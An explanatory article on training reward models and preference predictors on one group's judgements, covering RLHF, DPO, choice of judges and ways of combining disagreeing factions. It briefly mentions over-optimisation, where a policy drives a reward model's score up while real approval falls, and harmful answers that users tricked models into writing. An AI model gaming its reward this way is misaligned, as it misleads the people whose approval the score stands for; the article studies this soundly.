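# Training language models to satisfy one group's judgements with learned preference predictors

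## What it means to train a model on one group's judgements

An advocacy organisation might ask its members to rate a few thousand texts, train a model to predict the ratings, and use that model to score a chatbot's drafts. Open Paws, which makes AI tools for animal advocates, offers a scoring model of this sort. Such a model is called a *preference predictor*. Given a prompt and some candidate answers, it estimates how the members of a *target group* would rank them. The group could also be a profession, a company, an online community or a country.

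A developer can fine-tune another language model using the predictor's scores as the reward, so that the model's outputs move towards what the group would rank highly. If the developer cannot alter the other model, they can instead use the predictor to pick the best of several answers it generates (best-of-n selection). Nearly all of the method comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train the first ChatGPT, but here the feedback comes from one particular group.

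### From rankings to a reward model

After its first training, on web text, a language model has learned only to continue text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a large model at this stage with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with executive orders, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops. In part of this further training, developers have the model imitate good answers. In the rest, they use people's comparisons of answers, because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

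Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues described an early version of the procedure for language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). For each prompt, they sampled four continuations from a version of GPT-2 and asked people to choose the best. They had tried asking for absolute scores, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. With 5,000 choices, they shifted the model's style enough that people preferred its text to the untuned model's 86% of the time.

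Three years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same approach to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Their judges ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of *K* outputs yields *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine outputs gives 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same prompt are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the preference predictor overfitted in a single pass, so they had to feed in all the pairs from each prompt together. For a small group counting its data, 36 pairs from one member looking at one prompt are therefore worth much less than 36 separate judgements.

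The thing that learns from these pairs is itself a language model, except that its last layer outputs a single number in place of next-word probabilities. Once that number serves as the reward in training, the predictor goes by the name *reward model*. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

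$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two answers, and *r* is the score. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 means judges prefer the higher-scored answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%.

Training then consists of choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

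$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where *y_w* is the answer the judge preferred and *y_l* the one the judge passed over. If the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss; if it scores that answer 1 point lower, the pair adds 1.31. Pairs in the wrong order therefore pull hardest on the parameters.

Both formulas use only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, as Lambert points out. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences and the best policy the same. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a fundraising letter that scores 4 is not necessarily better liked than a reply to a critic that scores 2. An organisation that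 wants a cut-off ("send nothing below 3") cannot get it from comparisons. It could use absolute ratings, but the judges would have to use the scale consistently, which Ziegler and colleagues found people do badly.

### Fine-tuning against the score

With a reward model in hand, the developer turns to the language model that will actually talk to people, the *policy*. The policy writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The goal is to maximise

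$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the *reference model*, π_ref, which is the policy as it stood before this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

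The penalty keeps the model's text close to the reference model's, because the reward model was trained only on judgements of such text and its scores become unreliable elsewhere. If training moves the model too far from the reference model, the predicted score keeps rising while real approval falls, a failure known as over-optimisation. The penalty also keeps the answers varied. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the judges assessed only style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

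This objective has an exact solution, and it is worth looking at:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model produces two drafts equally often, and the group prefers draft A to draft B by 60 to 40. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is a score gap of about 0.4. With β at 1, the ideal policy writes A rather than B 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, it writes A 98% of the time, so a setting the group didn't choose has turned its mild preference into near-uniform output.

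The method can greatly increase the judges' approval of a model's answers. InstructGPT's judges preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The reward model can also be much smaller than the policy it helps train. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters for every policy, including the largest.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution above and solved it for the reward, which comes out as β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) cheaply, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts one answer's reward from another's, and subtraction is all the Bradley–Terry model needs. What remains is a loss on the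 policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the push is strongest when the policy has the pair in the wrong order. In practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected answer's further, and the lost probability may go to answers that no judge saw. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning slightly outperforms DPO in most comparisons, that the data matter far more than the algorithm, and that most people should still start with DPO. DPO may well be enough for a group tuning a single open model. A group that wants to score drafts from several models, or from a *closed model* whose weights the provider does not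 publish, still needs a separate predictor.

Preference training is now only one of several stages. Developers also train models by imitation and by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, often over many rounds. So a group that fine-tunes a finished model usually starts with one that has already been trained on other people's preferences.

### Whose preferences ordinary training learns

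Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their procedure aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people". The group included about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, whom OpenAI hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The researchers also influenced those preferences. They chose contractors partly for agreeing with their own labels, wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Customers determined which prompts came up, and for most of the project those customers came off a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's employees.

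The same group can teach a model different things depending on the instructions it is given. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), which compares models trained on feedback from different social groups, finds that the result depends on both the judges' demographics and design choices. The choices it examines include rating scales and how disagreement is handled.

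InstructGPT appears to have learned preferences shared beyond the 40 contractors who supplied its training data. The researchers split the contractors into five sets, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the contractors left out with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for those included. Contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. A separate team that had contributed no training data and taken no screening test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. But that team came from the same vendors, so the results are good evidence that the learned preferences extend to similar workers doing similar paid tasks, and weak evidence about anyone else.

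Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that these were the right people. They thought it was impossible to train one system to satisfy everyone's preferences at once. They suggested models that developers could condition on particular groups' preferences, or easily fine-tune for those groups, but added that such models might still affect people outside them.

Researchers have since built such models, some from real people's preferences and some from simulated ones. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, trained a reward model on general preferences and then fine-tuned it for each of four domains, including business and academia. ChatGPT played the practitioners in each domain, so the work tests the training method but not how well it captures a real profession's judgements. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) defines a group as any collection of agents and addresses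 the common problem of having many groups but little data from each. *ComPO* (2024) used preferences from Reddit communities and gave the model each preference's community as an input. Human judges and language-model judges both preferred the results.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings of chatbot conversations by people in seven countries, including Chile and New Zealand, to test how well a reward model can predict each country's choices. A *general reward model*, trained on broad preference data from no particular group, predicted 58.6% of choices correctly on average. Fine-tuning it on each country's own data raised the average to 62.1%, though accuracy fell for South Africa. The best version of the paper's method, which concentrates on pairs where the country's judges and the general model differ, reached 63.4%.

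One further result helps to explain these small gains. The researchers also tested the models on distinctively national preferences, excluding pairs where the general model already matched the country's judges. The model with ordinary fine-tuning agreed with the judges on only 27% of the remaining pairs. A predictor trained on a group's judgements can therefore still give mostly the general answer on questions where the group is unusual. Oh and colleagues do not aim to make that figure as high as possible. They deliberately give less weight to the most extreme disagreements, which may be labelling errors or views that would skew the model. That choice is defensible, but it means that someone outside the group decides which of the group's opinions get less weight.

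### One group, one person, everyone

Fitting a model to a group is easy to confuse with fitting it to each individual or to the whole population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both adaptation to a culture and adaptation to a single user as "steerable" pluralism, since both make a model follow a specified set of values. That describes the mechanism fairly, but the two have different tests of success. For that reason, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) treat personalisation as a separate problem in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works. A personalised model succeeds if it predicts what one nurse wants, but this is no evidence that nurses in general would accept its answers. A model that they do accept may still regularly annoy that one nurse.

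Averaging over everyone fails in another way. If a population divides into groups that do not overlap, its overall preferences are a weighted sum of theirs:

$$P(y\mid x) = \sum_g w_g(x)\,P(y\mid x,g)$$

Here *w_g* is group *g*'s share of the population. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% prefer option A, and in the other 20% do, so the population as a whole is evenly split. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the population exactly but is wrong by 60 percentage points on each group.

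Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model fitted to the pooled judgements learns a score gap of zero between the two options, so it doesn't push the policy toward either. Predictors fitted to each group separately would learn gaps of about 1.4, in opposite directions. On questions that divide the groups evenly, a general reward model therefore contains no signal, and where one group is larger or supplied more of the data, the signal is mostly that group's. Adapting a general reward model to one group can thus require more than a small correction.

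Training a language model to maximise a group's reward model does not generally reproduce the spread of opinion within the group. Wu and Bodhwani call that aim distributional pluralism. If a group splits 60 to 40 on a question, the model's answers should split 60 to 40 too. Maximising reward produces that split only if β, the weight on the KL penalty, happens to have the right value.

Defining the group more narrowly does not remove the averaging problem, because most groups have factions. An animal advocacy organisation may contain people who want larger cages and people who want none, and if it pools their ratings into one predictor, their preferences can cancel out. Narrower groups also have fewer members to ask, so the estimates get noisier.

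## Deciding who speaks for the group and combining their disagreements

Most groups have factions, so an organisation that wants a preference predictor has to decide whom to ask and what to do when they disagree. A nurses' union, for example, could ask volunteers, its own staff, randomly chosen members, or the patients whose care it says it defends. These people would rank the same answers differently, and the predictor learns only from the ones the union picks.

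### Choosing the judges

Volunteers cost the least, but an open call mostly reaches people with spare time and strong views. In a union, for example, it misses members who pay their dues and agree with most of what the union does but never open the newsletter.

Staff and leaders know the organisation's positions, catch factual errors and can keep to one standard over weeks of rating. Using only them as raters leaves out members who disagree with the leadership. Staff and leaders also have their own interests. A fundraising team, for example, may come to favour whatever brings in donations.

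A random sample of members reflects the group's proportions on average, if the people drawn answer. If only one in ten replies, the sample is again made up of volunteers. Small samples can also miss small factions. If 5% of members belong to a faction, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. An organisation that knows its factions can avoid this by sampling each one separately and weighting the results by faction size.

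The people a group serves know things its members don't, such as what it is like to receive a nurse's advice. But they may lack the expertise to judge technical questions, and they may not share the group's aims. Some, such as animals, cannot give judgements at all, so a predictor for animal advocates can only capture the judgements advocates make on the animals' behalf.

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) discusses the distinction between a delegate, who does what constituents want, and a trustee, who does what he or she thinks best for them. For a preference predictor, this distinction matters mainly for the wording of the question. The same nurse could give three different rankings when asked "Which answer do you prefer?", "Which answer would most members prefer?" and "Which answer would do patients the most good?" With a large random sample, the union can ask people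 for their own preferences. Five staff members' own preferences cannot stand in for those of the membership, so the staff have to answer as delegates or as trustees. If nobody tells them which, the predictor will learn some mixture of the two.

### How two large datasets chose their judges

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes its judges in unusual detail. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to talk with 21 language models. Each participant first filled in a survey asking for demographic details, a description of their values and a short "constitution" for an AI. They then held about six conversations on subjects they chose and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so the ratings reflect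 the participants' own preferences.

For the United Kingdom and the United States, the researchers recruited samples of 300 people matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies with quotas, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. The participants were born in 75 countries, but they all spoke English and did paid tasks online, and the sample as a whole skews White, Western and educated. The two census-matched samples were also somewhat skewed.

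Every rating links to the profile of the person who gave it, which is rare in preference datasets. *PRISM-X* (2026) therefore uses the data for personalised fine-tuning. Kirk and colleagues used it to test how much the choice of judges matters. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a representative sample, found the language model each panel rated highest, and measured how much the rest of the population liked that model. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. The American sample as a whole liked the models picked by panels of 100 American men less than those picked by representative panels.

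The models chosen by panels of 100 white people seemed to suit the whole population better than those chosen by representative panels, while leaving non-white participants worse off. An organisation that checks only average approval would count this as an improvement, so it needs to measure approval within each faction too. The panels in Kirk and colleagues' study chose among 21 finished models, and they could have a larger or smaller effect on a model fine-tuned to please them.

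The judges can also affect which subjects the predictor learns about. Participants in the United States brought up abortion more than participants elsewhere, and older participants asked more about elections and travel. If a union's volunteers write their own prompts, the union will get plenty of data on the subjects those volunteers care about and little on others.

OpenAI wrote the prompts itself for the other large collection, *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contested matters, ranked four prepared answers to each, and explained their choices. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language.

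OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it seems, because it measures agreement with one model's reading of a document that leaves much open to interpretation, and that model had already been trained on human preferences.

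In Pitkin's terms, OpenAI then acted as a trustee. It adopted some of the changes the rankings suggested, postponed some and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It weighed risks such as mass political manipulation, which someone ranking four answers has no particular reason to think about. It did not take its final proposals back to the participants. An organisation may have good reasons to overrule its judges, but it should not then describe the result as what its members want.

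*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents another part of the same study, in which participants rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own. After cleaning, the full version has around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and many contradict each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include Islamic context. The researchers also made a distilled version with at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and it includes neither of these two.

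Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the distilled version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. In a follow-up study, they compared both versions with the crowd's overall ranking of new answers. The full version put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd, and the distilled version 76%. Dropping minority criteria did not reduce agreement on this test because the crowd's overall ranking had already averaged out the minority's views. The researchers would have had to test against the minority's own rankings to detect the loss of those views.

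### What a single score does with disagreement

Hitzig and colleagues computed the crowd's ranking by averaging the positions that participants gave each answer, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. A reward model trained in the ordinary way follows the same rule, even if nobody chooses it.

Suppose 60% of an organisation's judges rank three drafts A over B over C, and 40% rank them B over C over A. They compare every pair equally often. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, which gives it 1.2 expected wins. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, which gives it 1.4. C gets 0.4. A reward model that fits a single Bradley–Terry score to each draft will therefore rank B first, although 60% of the judges prefer A to B.

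The reason lies in the training loss. Let *p_ij* be the share of judges who prefer draft *i* to draft *j*. When the loss is at its minimum, nudging any one score up or down makes no difference to it, and this requires, for every draft *i*,

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for draft *i*, and the right side is the draft's actual number of wins. A draft with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the scores must rank the drafts by their actual wins. In this example the scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58% of judges prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A to B. More data would not fix this, because no three scores can reproduce all three percentages.

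Fine-tuning then magnifies the error. If the reference model writes the three drafts equally often and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the ideal policy writes B about 21 times as often as A.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as which judge is answering. They proved that when there is hidden context and every pair of answers is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers by their Borda count, meaning their average probability of beating another answer.

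B may be the right winner, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. Suppose the majority values A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the minority values B at 1 and A at 0. B then averages 0.94 and A 0.6, so B is the better draft to send. But if the majority values B at 0.1 and the minority values it at 0.2, with A's values unchanged, B averages only 0.14 and A is better. The rankings are identical in both cases, so the organisation can't tell from rankings alone which case it is in, however many it collects.

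The better objection is that the organisation has adopted an odd voting rule without noticing. The weak drafts that a developer happens to include can decide which of the strong ones wins. C is nobody's favourite draft, yet if the developer had left it out, A would have won by 60 to 40. The result also depends on how often the judges compare each pair. If they had compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the model would have ranked A first.

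Judges can also gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the example, if slightly more than a third of A's supporters pretended to rank C above B, A would win. Paid strangers on Prolific have little reason to do this, but members of a divided organisation have much more if they know that their rankings will train its chatbot.

### How much the rankings leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' comparisons. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention it less, which saves most users a slight annoyance but seriously harms the students who needed the money. The researchers proved that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

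Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad the loss can get. They define a training method's *distortion* as the best average utility that any policy could have achieved, divided by the average utility the method actually achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. They assume that each judge has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and compares answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. Let *s* stand for how closely choices follow utilities, so that a judge who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one with probability σ(*s*). If each judge makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

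$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible answers. For *s* = 1 this is 1.08, and for *s* = 5, where judges almost always pick correctly between the best and worst answers, it is 2.5. It may seem strange that more reliable judges make things worse. But a judge who always picks her preferred answer, however slight the preference, gives no sign of how strongly she feels. Judges who waver over close calls do.

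The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. Take *s* = 5, and suppose a fifth of members value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining four fifths value that answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks its favourite. The majority's preference is weak, so it chooses another answer over that one only about 62% of the time. Overall, every comparison splits almost exactly 50–50, even though the minority's favourite has an average value of 0.2 and the other answers have 0.08.

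No training method can beat this bound, but ordinary RLHF and DPO can do considerably worse. Gölz and colleagues show that for large *s* their distortion can be at least about twice the bound. If the policy must also stay near the reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially with *s*. In their example, judges mostly compare two likely drafts against a third that the reference model hardly ever writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the two likely drafts in the wrong order. The researchers leave open how large the distortion can get when the compared answers come from the reference model itself, as is common. Their example still gives a small group with a limited budget good reason to spend it on comparing answers that its own model is likely to give.

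Nash learning from human feedback does reach the bound. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. In the A/B/C example, this policy always writes A, which beats each of the other drafts by 60 to 40, so 40% of the judges would get their least favourite draft every time. The bound applies to average utility across all the judges and doesn't guarantee any level of utility for a particular faction.

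*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every faction on a list at once, even when factions overlap. Its method trains one policy that receives each user's group memberships as input. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person in training, average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. The method works by giving different users different answers, so it would suit a helpline for members but not a press release, where everyone reads the same text.

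Brodkey and colleagues also prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share the same favourite answer and the policy is allowed to move far enough from the reference model to give it. So ordinary comparisons may be enough for a group whose members mostly agree, provided the developer uses a method with this guarantee. The alternatives below are more worth considering for a group with lasting factions.

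### Predicting each judge and choosing how to combine them

A developer can predict how each judge would react and combine the predictions by a rule the organisation has picked, instead of fitting one score to everybody. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues did this for political questions in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). People in the UK, in groups of four or five, each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the speed limit. A 70-billion-parameter language model used the opinions to write statements that the group might agree on, and the participants rated the statements.

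Bakker and colleagues did not build a separate predictor for every participant. They trained one reward model that reads the question, a single person's opinion and a candidate statement, and predicts how much that person would agree. At test time, the system wrote 16 candidates, scored each one for every member of the group, combined the scores and kept the best. To combine them, the researchers used a family of *social welfare functions* from economics:

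$$W_\alpha(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here *u_i* is the predicted agreement of person *i*, and α sets how much inequality counts against a statement. At α = 0 the formula gives the average. As α grows, the result approaches the score of the least satisfied person. Suppose one statement scores 6, 6 and 1 with three people and another scores 4 with each of them. At α = 0 the first statement scores higher, by 4.3 to 4. At α = 1, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, the second scores higher, by 4 to 3.3.

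Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a model that was only prompted more than 70% of the time. Its best statement also beat the best opinion written by another member of the group 65% of the time, though the people who wrote those opinions weren't trying to find agreement. In 41% of the rounds where the group started out divided, at least one statement had everyone's support. Most of the gain over prompting seems to have come from fine-tuning on well-rated statements. Picking the best of 16 with the reward model added a smaller but statistically significant improvement.

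Bakker and colleagues quietly left some members' opinions out of the model's input. Those members agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less, on a seven-point scale, than members whose opinions were included, though they rated the writing about equally good. This suggests that the system was responding to the particular people in the group and not just writing statements that anyone would like.

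However, the choice of welfare function made no reliable difference. Statements picked to satisfy the group on average satisfied the least happy member about as well as statements picked to satisfy that member. This may not hold elsewhere, because the system was choosing among 16 statements written by a model already trained to write agreeable ones, and about half of the questions didn't divide the group at all.

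The researchers assumed that a given score means the same thing for everyone. But comparisons between statements determine only the gaps between a person's scores, so each person's scores may be off by an arbitrary constant. These constants do not affect which statement wins when the organisation averages the scores, but they can change who counts as the least satisfied person when it tries to protect that person.

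The study involved 3,211 participants and cost about £46,000. An organisation would also have to collect a written opinion from each judge on each question, which is feasible for a committee drafting a position but not for a chatbot that answers thousands of different prompts.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses past ratings to model each judge's tastes. Its dataset has 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. When the ratings are reduced to toxic or not toxic, raters disagree with each other 36% of the time. The model takes in the comment, the rater's identity and the groups the rater belongs to, and predicts that person's rating, much as a film site predicts what a customer will think of a film.

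The user then specifies what kind of person should fill each seat on a jury, which often has 12 seats. The system draws many juries that fit the specification, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median across juries. The median keeps a few badly modelled people from changing the result much, but it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes about most jurors. A union could give four seats to ward nurses, four to managers and four to patients, and change the allocation later without collecting new ratings.

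Eighteen moderators of online communities tried designing juries. They chose 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the dataset's make-up implied, and 31.5 times as many non-binary ones. Their juries changed 14% of the system's decisions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 on average, against 1.05 for a standard model that learns one rating for everybody. An error of 0.62 is still large if the organisation cares what particular people think.

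Jury learning makes the choice of whose judgements count explicit, which is its main advantage over a single reward model, but the choice can still be unfair. Whoever allocates the seats now decides how much influence each faction has, which previously depended on how raters were sampled, and leaders who dislike a faction can give it no seats. Gordon and colleagues had over half a million ratings and personal details about every rater. A small organisation will have far fewer ratings, and in a group of 80 people, knowing someone's age, job and ethnicity may be enough to identify them.

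Even an organisation that plans to train a single reward model should record which judge gave which ranking, under a pseudonym if necessary. This takes almost no extra effort, and without these records nobody can later build a jury or check how a faction fared.

If the records are already lost, distributional preference learning may help. Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, and the range is wide where judges seem to disagree. They tried it on a dataset in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, without labelling which was which. In one version of the method, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined, which showed that something hidden was affecting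 the choices.

A developer can also score each answer by the low end of its range. When comparing a safe answer with a harmful one that a user had tricked a model into writing, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases. Scoring by the low end cut this to 13%, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. For a divided organisation, though, this method means marking down anything controversial, including positions that most members want it to take.

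### Protecting the worst-off faction

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each faction and then fine-tune the policy to do as well as possible by whichever faction is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big\}$$

An algorithm sorts the judges into clusters by their choices while it trains a reward model for each cluster, so the developer doesn't need to know the factions beforehand.

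Their argument for doing this starts from a theorem about ordinary training with a single reward. The theorem gives a minimum for how much worse a faction must do than it would under a policy trained for it alone. This minimum is larger when the faction's preferences are more unusual and smaller when the faction makes up more of the judges. They call this an impossibility result, which slightly overstates a lower bound on a shortfall, but their experiment shows the effect clearly enough. A majority of the judges wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones, and ordinary training produced very positive reviews and ignored length.

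In the A/B/C example, suppose each judge gets 2 points from their favourite draft, 1 from the next and 0 from the last, and ignore the KL penalty. The max-min policy writes B two thirds of the time and A one third, which gives both factions 4/3 points on average. A policy that always wrote B would give the majority only 1. An ordinary reward model favours B, and Nash learning always picks A. The same judges can therefore get three different chatbots, depending on a choice of method that most of them would never hear about.

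Max-min training works worst for the smallest factions, which need it most. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority did badly until it made up about 20% of the judges, because a reward model trained on only a few people's choices is inaccurate, so the policy was trained to satisfy a wrong estimate of what the minority wanted. They propose learning the features that all factions share from everyone's data, and using each faction's own data only to weight those features. This improved win rates over the original method by up to 20%.

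Even with accurate reward models, max-min gives a faction of 2% the same protection as one of 40%. An organisation may want that for members whom a bad answer would seriously harm, but probably not for a handful of people who joined last month to change its position. The clustering algorithm can't distinguish these two groups.

Each faction's rewards also contain arbitrary constants, so comparisons alone cannot show which faction is worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues address this by assuming a restricted form for the rewards. A developer could instead measure how much each faction gains over the reference model's answers, which cancels the constants. But a faction whose members choose less consistently would still show smaller gains, so it might look worse off than it is.

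## Training a predictor from a small number of judgements

Small factions fare badly because a reward model trained on a few people's choices is inaccurate. A whole organisation can also have too few choices to train an accurate one. If 20 members each compare 25 pairs of answers, the organisation has 500 comparisons, while the Reddit dataset built for *ComPO* has 1.37 million.

A language model with billions of parameters can memorise 500 comparisons without learning much that applies to new ones. Developers therefore also use other sources, such as a general reward model, other groups' judgements or posts the group has already written. None of these sources is the group's own judgements, so a predictor that relies on them can look accurate while missing what is distinctive about the group.

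### Adapting a general reward model

A group shares many of its preferences with most people. Nurses, for example, also prefer answers that are complete and on topic. A general reward model has already learned these shared preferences, so developers can use the group's few judgements to teach it where the group differs.

Oh and colleagues did this for seven countries with ratings from PRISM. Their method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization, first scores both answers in every pair with the general model and turns the scores into a probability that the judge's preferred answer, *y₊*, beats the other, *y₋*. It keeps the pair only if this probability is below a threshold τ:

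$$p_{\text{glo}}(y_+\succ y_-\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_+)-r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_-)\big)<\tau$$

Setting τ to 0.5 keeps only the pairs where the general model picked the wrong answer. The tuned version uses 0.7 and keeps 58% of the data, including pairs where the general model was right by a small margin.

The second step gives each remaining pair a weight in the training loss:

$$W(y_+,y_-)=\min\Big(e^{\,(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_+)-r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_-))/\beta},\;1\Big)$$

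Here β sets how steeply the weight falls, and is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. With β at 1, a pair the general model ranked correctly gets full weight, and a pair it ranked wrongly by 1.4 points gets a quarter of that. The training therefore concentrates on pairs that the general model scored closely.

Oh and colleagues tested each predictor twice, on all of a country's test pairs and on only those where the general model disagreed with the judge. Accuracy on the remaining pairs, where the general model agreed, follows approximately from these two figures:

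| Training | All pairs | General model agreed | General model disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1% | about 87% | 27.4% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | about 36% | 63.0% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | about 92% | 18.2% |
| Both, tuned | 63.4% | about 88% | 28.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning corrected 27% of the general model's wrong answers but made about 13% of its right answers wrong. The gain over the general model is the small difference between the number of answers corrected and the number made wrong.

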